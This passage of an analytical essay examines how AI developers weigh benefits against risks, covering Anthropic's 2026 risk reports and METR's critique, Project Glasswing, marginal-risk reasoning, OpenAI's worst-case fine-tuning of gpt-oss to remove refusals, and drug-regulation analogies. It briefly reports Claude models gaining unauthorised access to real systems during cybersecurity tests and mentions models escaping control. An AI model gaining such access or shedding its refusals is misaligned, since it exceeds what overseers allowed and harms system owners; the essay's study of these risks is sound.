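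Anthropic could answer that the February report did not need such precision. If the risks really are very low, even modest benefits outweigh them, and the company expects the benefits section to become "more load-bearing" if risks rise. This reasoning is sound for the four listed dangers, but it makes the determination depend almost entirely on the ratings.

### METR's review of the automated-research rating

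METR checked one of those ratings, Anthropic's rating of the risk from automated research as very low. Anthropic had chosen it because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to do all the work of Anthropic's researchers. The rating was important to get right because Anthropic thinks the value at stake could be several times larger than for any of the other dangers.

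Anthropic's tests had largely stopped being useful for ruling out that Opus 4.6 matched an entry-level researcher. On one internal set of research tasks, the model scored at or near the maximum on most of them. On another set it scored 0.613, and Anthropic could rule out a match only below 0.6. Anthropic also asked 16 of its technical staff whether better tools were more than 50% likely to make the model a full replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. It reported that none of them thought so.

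METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* identifies this survey as the main basis for the rating. In the original review, METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion and that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. It also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

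For example, an engineer who put the chance of a full replacement at 40% would have answered "no", just like a colleague who put it at 1%, even though 40% would be alarming. And even if all 16 had answered "no" and were a random sample, up to about 17% of the staff could hold the opposite view, at the 95% confidence level.

METR's other main objection is that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it fully replaces researchers. In the survey, staff estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%, or a doubling. This need not double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power and time for experiments. Still, the estimates suggest a risk that a question about full replacement would not reveal.

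METR would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating based on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated research in any important field. The tests are good support, but the absence of reports is weaker evidence because a company that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it.

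METR's review shows an advantage of publishing the reasoning. An outside group could find the weak step, explain why it was weak and describe better evidence, which it could not have done if the lab had said only that the risk was acceptable. But the review covered only the section on automated research, not the list of benefits or the final weighing.

### Biology research and stricter filters

In February, the benefits of research directly affected one of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic runs filters that check requests and replies in real time and block help with known chemical and biological weapons. It had not extended them to every use that might help a well-funded team design a new weapon, because many of the same questions arise in ordinary life-science research. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether any way of reducing this risk to a very low level would do society more good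 than harm. It therefore accepted a higher risk rating for new weapons than for known ones, partly to avoid hindering research.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model must solve hard problems that combine data analysis with biological reasoning. Opus 4.6 scored 0.615, against 0.573 for human experts. Anthropic describes the tasks as beneficial, but it lists the score as evidence about weapons risk because a model that speeds up medical research may also speed up weapons research.

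A rough calculation shows how a lab could weigh the cost of stricter filters against the harm they might prevent. Anthropic cites an estimate that COVID-19 reduced the world's economic output by $13.8 trillion, not counting the deaths. Suppose stricter filters would slow research at a cost of $1 billion a year. They would be worth having if they cut the yearly chance of a pandemic of that size by more than about 1 in 14,000. Anthropic published neither the cost of the filters nor the reduction in risk, so an outsider can't tell whether it weighed them correctly. The cost would also be much easier for the company to estimate, because biologists will complain when their requests are blocked, but nobody can identify an attack that a filter prevented.

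Gated access reduces the conflict. Anthropic lets vetted users work without the filters, and one large life-sciences company can have up to 10,000 exemptions. Since November 2025, Anthropic has granted exemptions at large organisations to individual employees who need them, rather than to the whole organisation. Each exemption restores some of the lost benefit but also creates another account that a criminal could steal.

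The balance has since moved towards caution. Under version 3.4 of its policy, once a model can replace the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to a wider set of uses. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company already put "draconian" filters on everything biological when it released Claude Mythos 5.

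### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) called it the company's most capable model to date. Selected organisations got access through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and repairing security flaws, which Anthropic backed with $100 million in usage credits. *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only* (Carvão, 2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the members and calls the programme a departure from how companies had previously released their proprietary frontier models.

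The model had found thousands of significant flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes one that went unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, had gone undetected through five million automated tests. Anthropic expected other developers, some perhaps less committed to safety, to build models with similar abilities soon, and it wanted defenders to have the tool first.

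Weighing benefits against risks explains this decision well, because limiting access reduces the risks more than the benefits. A few dozen large software makers can repair code that billions of people use, so they can produce a large share of the defensive benefit. Most possible attackers are outside that group. With general access, attackers and defenders would have started at the same time, and attackers need only one unrepaired flaw.

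Parts of the benefit remain uncertain. A repair protects people only after they install it. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) predicted more attacks on known but unrepaired flaws in the following months, because AI was shortening the time between finding a flaw and exploiting it. Anthropic can count the flaws its partners find, but it can't count the attacks that repairs prevented. The count also leaves out losses among smaller firms and hospitals outside the programme, which had to wait for others to do the repairs.

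Gated access also let Anthropic revise the decision in steps. On June 2, it extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries (Anthropic, 2026). It then released a later model in two configurations, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and said it did so because of the model's powerful capabilities (Anthropic, 2026).

Anthropic's written scaling policy did not call for any of this. It sets no thresholds for cyberattacks, and the February report left them to other research. Anthropic's most prominent act of restraint in 2026 therefore concerned a harm that its formal weighing leaves out. This is to the company's credit, but it also means the published determination is a poor guide to how Anthropic makes its hardest release decisions.

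### The August 2026 report

The second Risk Report appeared on August 14. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) gives its four ratings, three of which are higher than in February.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or other misaligned behaviour in high-stakes settings | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | Low |
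| New chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) counts only two increases, treating automated research as unchanged, but Anthropic had given it the lower rating in February.

Anthropic said it changed its misalignment rating because it had become less certain after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during such tests. Benzinga reports that Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose the more cautious rating. Anthropic also began to act as though its models could significantly help people seeking chemical or biological weapons, and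 it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological filters.

According to Benzinga, Anthropic again found that its models' benefits to society outweighed their harms, but acknowledged that this could change as the models become more capable.

An unchanged verdict after three higher ratings might be right, because the benefits could exceed the risks by a wide margin and may have grown since February. But Anthropic has not said what combination of risks and benefits would fail the test, so an outsider can't tell a comfortable pass from a test that the company would pass in almost any circumstances.

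The August list of benefits is longer than February's. Mowshowitz says it includes Project Glasswing, support for some safety laws, refusals to allow certain military and surveillance uses, and work on the risk of job losses. Anthropic counts its caution over cyberattacks in Glasswing as a benefit, but its three main threat models (in August it treats both kinds of chemical and biological weapons together) do not include cyberattacks. The research on jobs raised the same difficulty in February. Mowshowitz finds some merit in several of the listed benefits but thinks they fall far short of what people had hoped for from Anthropic. He adds that the company can't be objective about whether its existence is good for the world.

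Anthropic put more numbers on the risks in August. For new biological weapons, Mowshowitz reports three estimates: each potential attacker has a 1–10% chance of trying to develop one, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success, and a finished weapon has a 5–20% chance of being used per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each attacker. With ten potential attackers, the total would be roughly 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range Mowshowitz gives.

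Anthropic expects such an attack to do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At the earlier figure of $13.8 trillion for the pandemic, that puts the expected damage between $7 billion and $2.8 trillion per decade. AI would account for only part of that, and Anthropic for only part of AI's share. The range is too wide to settle a close decision, but it is more useful than the word "low" because readers can see that the answer depends mostly on whether the high estimates are right, and critics can say which step they dispute. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks the estimated chance of use is far too low, especially for accidental releases.

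The policy leaves outside review mostly to Anthropic's discretion. A review is required when a report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and the report's public version omits important information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review, and Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for the August report.

### Meta's combination of limits and benefits

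In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta committed to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" risk level and not to release any model at the "high" level, in each case unless safeguards reduced the risk. It also said it would consider both benefits and risks when deciding how to develop and deploy its models. This most naturally means that benefits influence decisions about models below those levels but don't override the limits on models that reach them.

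This order protects against the most dangerous error, letting an inflated benefit outweigh a catastrophe that the developer has underestimated. But if a model just above the limit could cure a common cancer, Meta would have to withhold or reclassify it, and would be under great pressure to reclassify it. Below the limit, Meta's framework, like Anthropic's, includes no method for measuring benefits or for comparing them with harms that are too mild or too scattered to count as catastrophic.

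## Counting only the risk a release adds

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and tools already pose, whereas absolute risk is the whole risk a model poses, whatever else is available. Marginal risk therefore excludes harm that would happen even if the developer withheld the model, because people could use another model or an older tool instead. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, describes marginal risk as a growing focus of the leading AI companies and a generally sensible one.

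### When withholding prevents nothing

Suppose a free model already writes fraudulent emails in forty languages, and a second company has built one that writes them equally well. If the second company withholds its model, nobody is safer, because fraudsters keep using the first. Honest users lose whatever the new model did better, such as answering medical questions in Swahili. This can easily happen, because one company can freely publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release openly (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025).

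On the marginal view, a developer should count only the difference between the total harm in the world if it releases the model and the total if it does not. This difference is often easier to estimate than either total. For example, a tester can compare two models' answers to the same questions without knowing how many criminals there are.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends counting only the added risk when AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creating a new one, such as an AI system that escapes control. It adds that developers should state the increase in absolute terms, because 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks.

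How much risk a release adds depends on the kind of danger. Criminals choose among models, so a second model that is no better than the first gives them little. Accident risks, however, accumulate with each model. If three models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the third raises the chance that at least one escapes from 1.99% to 2.97%. That increase of 0.98 percentage points is almost the third model's full risk, so its developer can't subtract much for the other two.

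### Six steps, applied to phishing

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out six steps for estimating the marginal risk from deliberate misuse of open-weight models. One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends an email tailored to its recipient to obtain money or a password. They used the steps to assess a 2023 study by Hazell, which argued that language models could help criminals do this on a large scale.

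| Step | What the analyst has to establish | What Kapoor and colleagues found in Hazell's study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would misuse the model, and how | Clear: low-skilled criminals plan the scam and leave the writing to a model |
| Existing risk | How much harm happens without open models | Partial: examples of successful scams, but no estimate of their total effect |
| Existing defences | What already stops the misuse | Little on how well email services and operating systems block scams |
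| Evidence of added risk | What open models change, given those defences | Nothing on whether they help criminals get past the filters |
| Ease of defence | How well society could respond | Partial: some AI-based defences, but not whether existing ones would hold |
| Assumptions | What the conclusion depends on | Not examined |

Suppose a gang sends a million scam emails a month. Filters stop 99% of them, 1% of the people who receive the other 10,000 fall for the scam, and each victim loses $1,000. That makes 100 victims and $100,000 in losses a month before the new model is released. If the model's tailored messages fool 2% of recipients instead, losses double to $200,000, so the release adds $100,000 a month in harm.

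But if the gang already has a rival's model that fools 1.9%, losses were already $190,000 and the release adds only $10,000. If email services respond by stopping 99.5% of messages, losses fall back to $100,000. These figures all depend on the gang sending the same number of emails. If lower writing costs let it send twice as many, losses reach $400,000 before any new defence. The analyst has to state the assumed number of emails, because it affects the estimate as much as the model's abilities do.

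### What researchers have measured

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to seven studies, each on a different misuse, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They said this did not make the studies wrong, only insufficient to show that open models had increased the risk to society. A developer that wants to publish a model could easily mistake this result for evidence of no added risk, but added risk that hasn't been measured could still be large.

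Their own two analyses reached different conclusions. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use the new ones too. They found the marginal risk considerable for fake intimate images. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a Telegram bot had produced more than 100,000 with older techniques. But open models let people without technical skill make them of a specific person, on a laptop or even a phone, and those models can't be recalled.

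The finding on software flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview was finding thousands of serious flaws, and Anthropic limited access to give defenders a head start. Mythos Preview's weights are not public, so its results do not refute a finding about open models, but a developer could hardly rely on the 2024 rating now.

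Later work on phishing has improved models of the risk more than counts of victims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) includes a scenario in which criminals use deceptive emails against wealthy, data-rich targets. It estimates every factor in the attack twice, first assuming that AI gives no significant help and then assuming that all attackers use AI fully. The difference is the marginal risk of AI as a whole, so a developer deciding whether to release one more model would still need to work out that model's share.

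Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that AI-assisted scams and fraud were well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity were limited. Later that year, Tse, Galeev and colleagues wrote in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that most evaluations still did not systematically compare models with existing tools. The gap that Kapoor and colleagues found in 2024 has therefore narrowed only a little.

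### OpenAI's tests before gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe how the company tried to find the most dangerous use an attacker could make of the larger model. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain the model but not build a similar one from scratch.

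The researchers first trained the model further, rewarding it for complying with harmful requests, until it refused almost none. They then trained it to use a web browser and answer expert questions for biology, and trained it on hacking contests for cybersecurity. They compared the retrained model with three open-weight rivals and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had placed below its High threshold in both fields.

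| Compared with | How the retrained gpt-oss did in biology |
|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | One point better on tacit laboratory knowledge, worse on OpenAI's other tests, similar on SecureBio's |
| Kimi K2 (open) | About equal on tacit knowledge |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open) | Slightly better on laboratory protocols, and about 3–5 points better on SecureBio's tests |
| All three open rivals | No clear difference on long written answers, clearly better at troubleshooting |

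The retrained model did worse overall than o3 in OpenAI's tests in both fields. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing what was already possible. They wrote that this conclusion contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

Two features of the comparison bias it in opposite directions. OpenAI did not retrain the rival models, so it understated what an attacker could already do with them and made gpt-oss appear to add more risk than it did. But it used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get from o3 through jailbreaks. A real attacker would also have to avoid OpenAI's monitoring and could lose the account. To the extent that the comparison overstated attackers' access to o3, it made gpt-oss appear to add less risk than it did.

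OpenAI relied more on the comparison than in earlier releases because it could do so little once the model's weights were public. This is somewhat reasonable, since its rivals can't recall their weights either, so the baseline won't fall. But an error would be just as permanent. A model can also add little to what existing models can do and still be highly capable. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that on one biology task the best models, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

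### Clauses that depend on rivals

The gpt-oss tests compared what models can do, but some companies also consider rivals' safeguards when setting their own. GovAI describes clauses, like the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, that allow a company to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a model with similar abilities and weaker safeguards. The reasoning is that attackers will use the less protected model, so strict filters elsewhere stop few of them and still get in the way of biologists and security staff. That holds only if attackers can switch. A rival's model may score as well on a test but be harder to run, or worse at the step where the attacker is stuck.

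Anthropic also has a clause for strengthening its safeguards in response to competitors. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

Anthropic also makes marginal-risk arguments harder to use. When such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve the Risk Report. Normally the executives only inform them of it. If Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and relies partly on a marginal-risk argument, it must publish what it knows about competitors' abilities and safeguards and how this affected its assessment. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. It promises always to acknowledge a significant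 absolute risk, even if its own contribution is small.

These precautions are sensible, because a company with competitors can always make this argument. Their weak point is that the policy does not define "major role". If executives present the comparison with rivals as minor, nobody else has to vote.

### Small additions compound

If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 5% over the previous level, each increase looks minor, but the risk ends up 63% higher than at the start (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63). After twenty releases, it is 165% higher. Bengio and colleagues warn of this effect, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging each open-weight release against the one before as a slippery slope.

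A fixed baseline prevents the drift. If the limit is 10% above the original level, the first release passes at 5% and the second fails at 10.25%. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 uses a fixed baseline, and so does Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which refers to a world with only the best models of 2023. But *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* reviews developers' safety policies and finds that they don't consistently specify whether the baseline includes today's AI models.

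Defenders of a moving baseline can reply that a fixed one holds the tenth developer responsible for what the other nine did. By withholding its model, that developer would prevent only the last increase in risk, from 55% to 63% above the starting level. This reply is fair, but it is much weaker when the developer made several of the earlier releases itself, because it would then be counting its own models as part of the background risk. The risk also compounds only if each model is a little more capable than the last, since ten equally capable models might add hardly more risk than one.

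The framework by Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, combines the two approaches. It scales the amount of testing to the gap between an open-weight model and the best closed ones, so a model well below the frontier gets lighter checks. It also sets red lines for unacceptable outcomes, and a model that crosses one stays unreleased pending re-evaluation. Developers should periodically review whether the cumulative trend calls for a different threshold.

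Their example of a cautious release is GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model first, then more users got access through an API, and the full weights came out only after the safety evaluations were complete.

### Each lab can cite the others

Two labs might have equally dangerous models, where a release by either causes 100 units of harm and a second release adds none. If each lab expects the other to release, each calculates that its own marginal risk is zero and releases. The total harm is 100 units, even though the two labs' marginal contributions add up to zero. If each had expected the other to hold back, the same method would have led both to withhold.

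*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies treat the risk from models they expect rivals to build as already present, each may act recklessly partly because it thinks the others will. A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, makes the point with an imagined virus research laboratory that has poor security and a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. The author doubts that the existence of other such laboratories would excuse it. The author also argues that with three to ten leading AI developers, one developer's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total.

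A reader disputed that arithmetic with an example of three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause the bad outcome. The total chance is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of them it is still 96%, so that developer adds 3.2 percentage points, about a thirty-first of the total. The reader's numbers are correct, but by the same calculation a company with an 80% chance of causing a disaster could report a marginal risk of about 3%.

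The counterfactual may still be true, since a lab that withholds a model alone may achieve little. But the labs could achieve a great deal together, and a lab that takes its rivals' behaviour as given in this calculation will never conclude that it should seek an agreement. To rely on the counterfactual, a lab would at least have to show that the rival model exists, because a model that others might build next year can still be prevented.

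### A baseline that nobody has observed

Marginal analysis requires an estimate of H₀, the harm that would happen anyway, and for many misuses the records of that harm are as poor as the records of harm from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) builds its baselines from historical frequencies, case studies, incident reports and expert judgement. These are probably the best sources available, but only expert judgement might account for frauds that nobody noticed.

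The error remains when the analyst subtracts one figure from the other. Suppose true fraud losses rise from $10 billion to $12 billion after a release, but the share that victims report falls from 10% to 8% because well-written scams are harder to recognise. Recorded losses then fall from $1 billion to $0.96 billion, and the release appears to have reduced fraud. A campaign that encourages victims to come forward could produce the opposite mistake.

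Test scores avoid this problem, which is one reason labs prefer them, but they measure what a model can do when it is released. Tse and colleagues warn that a comparison made then does not establish how much harm will follow, because others will keep modifying the model. They want developers to test again after any material change in training, tools or form of release.

### Counting benefits the same way

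If an existing model would have done much of the harm, it would probably have provided many of the benefits too. A programmer who saves an hour with a new model might have saved 50 minutes with last month's, so the release adds only ten minutes, even though usage figures record the whole hour.

The release in the first section has 100 units of benefit and 120 of harm. If existing models would account for 90% of each, the release adds 10 units of benefit and 12 of harm, so it still does more harm than good. A developer that compares the release's full benefit with only its added harm will instead report a gain of 88 (100 minus 12), which makes the imbalance in the records worse.

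Counting only the benefit and harm that a release adds can also rightly change the decision from withholding to releasing. Suppose a model's total benefit is 100 units and its total harm is 120. If existing models would provide 80% of that benefit and do 95% of that harm anyway, the release adds 20 units of benefit and 6 of harm, and withholding it would be a mistake.

However, evidence on added benefits is thin. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh marginal benefits against marginal risk and ignores the downsides of not releasing a model. They also say that the economic benefits of open models are largely undocumented, and that people may choose a model for its quality, in which case less of the benefit comes from its openness. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what advanced open-weight models contribute, so they had to infer it from related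 fields. They cite an estimate that open-source software adds about 2.2% to national economies in the long run. That figure covers a whole category of software built up over decades, so a developer can't use it to estimate what one more model would add.

Tse and colleagues ask developers to weigh the added risk of open release against its added benefit, and expect them to reach different conclusions about the same model. When a developer's rivals already offer something similar, the added risk and benefit may both be small, and the decision could depend on a difference that neither the developer's usage data nor its safety tests can detect.

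## Counting the cost of delay

When a developer holds a model back for six months, people go without the benefits it would have brought in that time. They never find out what they missed, so they don't complain and newspapers don't report it. But a harm after release may have an identifiable victim and date, and may be reported in the news. People who emphasize the losses from delay therefore think that records are more likely to omit benefits than harms, and that a cautious developer is more likely to wait too long than to release too soon.

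Economists worked out this argument for medicines decades before AI labs faced the problem.

### Two errors in drug approval

A drug agency can cause deaths by approving a drug that is harmful on balance or by delaying one that is beneficial on balance. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announces that a new drug will save lives, the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* asks how many people died waiting for it. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Peltzman Revisited* (2023) places these people in an "invisible graveyard". Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985) offers a rough way to count them: if a drug saves 1,000 lives a year, a one-year delay results in 1,000 deaths.

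Officials take most of the blame for bad approvals, so an official who wants to avoid blame will ask for another trial. As Seidman explains in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), grieving families can testify after a drug accident, and critics can blame a particular decision. The victims of delay are hard to identify. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, said Congress had held more hearings on approvals than the agency could count, but he could not find one in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug.

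Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, express this bias as a formula. Suppose a drug raises a patient's chance of survival by i, but its side effects lower that chance by r. If a death caused by the drug counts w times as much as a death from going without it, the patient should take the drug only if i is greater than w × r. If w is 1.5, patients should refuse a drug that saves 12% of them and kills 10%, because 1.5 × 10% is 15%. If w is 1, they should take it, and two more patients in every hundred survive. Viscusi and Zeckhauser favour setting w at 1, because the outcome for the patient is the same whichever way they die.

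### Peltzman's study of the 1962 drug law

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects abroad, Congress tightened control over drug testing and required companies to prove that new drugs worked. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the law had cut the number of new drugs from 41 a year to 16.

Peltzman modelled how the supply of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962. He used the model to forecast how many drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law.

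He then had to work out whether the missing drugs were any good, since Congress had meant to keep useless ones off the market. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, their demand for a new drug should have dropped as they gained experience with it. Demand had changed little four years after launch, so he concluded that doctors had wasted little money on useless drugs. Seidman gives his estimates of the effect on consumers.

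| Effect of the law | Value to consumers per year |
|---|---|
| Less spending on ineffective drugs | +$100 million |
| Fewer new drugs and less information about them | −$300–400 million |
| Less competition | −$50 million |
| Total | −$250–350 million |

Peltzman compared the loss to a 5–10% tax on prescriptions. In a more speculative analysis of safety, he suggested that Americans would probably be better off accepting a higher risk of another thalidomide to get major new treatments sooner.

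At a Senate hearing in 1973, Senator Gaylord Nelson challenged Peltzman to name one significant drug that Britain had and the United States lacked. Peltzman declined, saying that he was not a pharmacologist and that his case depended just as much on drugs that companies had never developed, which nobody can name. He did mention two heart drugs sold in Britain, practolol and oxprenolol, as examples of a lost benefit, but Seidman notes that further side effects of the drugs came to light after their launch there.

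The harm from a delay is easier to document when another country has already approved the drug. The pharmacologist William Wardell had more success with the FDA because he compared the United States and Britain drug by drug. In 1974, an FDA official conceded that some drugs available abroad offered gains in safety or effectiveness.

Peltzman's critics mainly objected that he blamed the law for the whole slowdown in new drugs. Gieringer points out that the slowdown began some months before the law took effect, and that other countries had one too. Drug companies may also have become more careful after thalidomide even without a new law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), compared the United States with Britain, which regulated drugs less strictly. Between the early and late 1960s, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell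 about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. They estimated that regulation had roughly doubled the average cost of a new American drug, and that this accounted for more than a third of the total increase in cost.

Critics also doubted that sales measure health. Gieringer notes that worthless patent medicines had often sold extremely well. Peltzman's dollar figures are therefore much less reliable than the evidence that the law slowed innovation, which is fairly good.

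Mulligan adds a cost that Peltzman's critics and defenders had mostly overlooked. People who can't get a new treatment turn to substitutes, which may be unsafe and which nobody has been required to test. The same could happen with AI if a patient who can't use a withheld medical model asks an older, less accurate chatbot instead.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The FDA earns nothing when a drug sells, and its officials take the blame if the drug does harm. An AI lab earns money from release and often escapes blame, because many harms are hard to trace to a model. Reminding FDA officials about the invisible graveyard may correct a bias towards delay, but reminding a lab's executives about it may strengthen their existing bias towards release.

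Companies also test a drug for a particular use. Doctors can prescribe it for others, and Viscusi and Zeckhauser report that about half the use of chemotherapy drugs is for purposes not on the label. Still, the label gives the agency a definite benefit to compare with a definite risk. A general-purpose model may debug software, advise a depressed teenager and translate a contract, so no single trial can measure its overall effect.

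An opinion writer in The Hill imagines a drug company that sells a product with known safety problems and tells people to start using it now to get a feel for what later versions will do. The writer argues that nobody would accept this. The comparison is fair for medical advice and companion chatbots, but weaker for a model that mostly helps programmers find bugs.

Delaying a release might also hold back benefits in medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* in which its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that on very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, against 36% for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80% against 47%.

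If that 33-point gap held in a hospital with 10,000 such emergency cases a year, a year's delay would mean 3,300 fewer correct diagnoses. But it may not hold, because the study used simulated cases. Real patients misremember their symptoms, and some recover despite a wrong diagnosis because the same treatment works for several conditions. Doctors might also trust the system in the fifth of cases where it is wrong. A trial in a few hospitals would give a better estimate without requiring general access.

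A lab could compare the good lost by waiting with what it expects to learn. Suppose a model would do a net 10 units of good a month. A three-month delay loses 30 units, so it is worthwhile only if the extra testing prevents more than 30 units of harm over the model's life. But the 10 units are an estimate. If unrecorded harms make the true figure negative, waiting is better than releasing the model, even if the tests find no fault.

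### Release as a way to find harms

OpenAI has argued that waiting also delays the discovery of harms. It calls its approach iterative deployment, which means releasing a series of steadily stronger systems and using what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI says in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that a gradual transition also gives institutions time to understand the technology and regulate it. About two years after opening its GPT-3 model to outside developers in 2020, OpenAI said it had learned things about misuse from real use that it could not have learned otherwise.

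A good theoretical argument supports this approach. Viscusi and Zeckhauser show that if two options have the same expected risk, someone who can learn and choose again should prefer the more uncertain one. Suppose one treatment has a known 5% yearly risk of serious harm, and another has a yearly risk that is equally likely to be 0% or 10%. A clinic tries the uncertain treatment for a year and learns its true risk. It keeps the treatment if the risk is 0% and otherwise switches to the known one. Its average risk in later years is 2.5%, half what it would have been if the clinic had used the known treatment from the start.

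The clinic gains only because it can see the harm within a year and then stop. Iterative deployment, like any staged release, therefore does little about harms that are slow or diffuse, or that come from a model whose weights are already public.

Releasing a model to learn about it can also shift the burden of proof. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) describes progress towards artificial general intelligence as continuous, with each system preparing people for the next. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the statement favoured release unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under that standard, a lack of evidence supports release, even though developers release the model partly to gather that evidence.

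A more recent case gives OpenAI's argument some support. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of an OpenAI model trained to work on tasks for long periods. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's whole course of action, and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

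The episode is good evidence that using a model reveals faults that tests miss. But OpenAI found these faults without releasing the model to the public, so the episode doesn't show that a public release was necessary. Public release would be more useful for finding out what criminals, children or lonely people do with a model, because a lab's staff are a poor substitute for them.

### GPT-2 in 2019

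OpenAI's release of GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs, shows what a lab can learn by releasing a model in stages. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the company's fears that people would use the model to write fake news, impersonate others in emails, and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI published the smallest of four versions in February 2019 and larger ones in May and August. The full model, about twelve times the size of the first, followed in November.

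Between release stages, OpenAI and its partners studied what GPT-2 could do. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible its text was, out of ten. The May version scored 6.07, the August version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made the company more inclined to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, and demonstrated this for four ideologies.

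OpenAI also looked for actual misuse, mainly by watching websites and anonymous forums where people had previously organised disinformation and harassment. Solaiman and colleagues group potential misusers by skill.

| Who might misuse GPT-2 | What OpenAI could see | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| People with few skills or resources | Public discussion | Some talk of misuse, by people who understood little of the technology |
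| Competent programmers | Public discussion and shared code | Chat-bot interfaces that could be misused, but no finished malicious product |
| States and sophisticated criminals | Very little | Nothing it could rely on |

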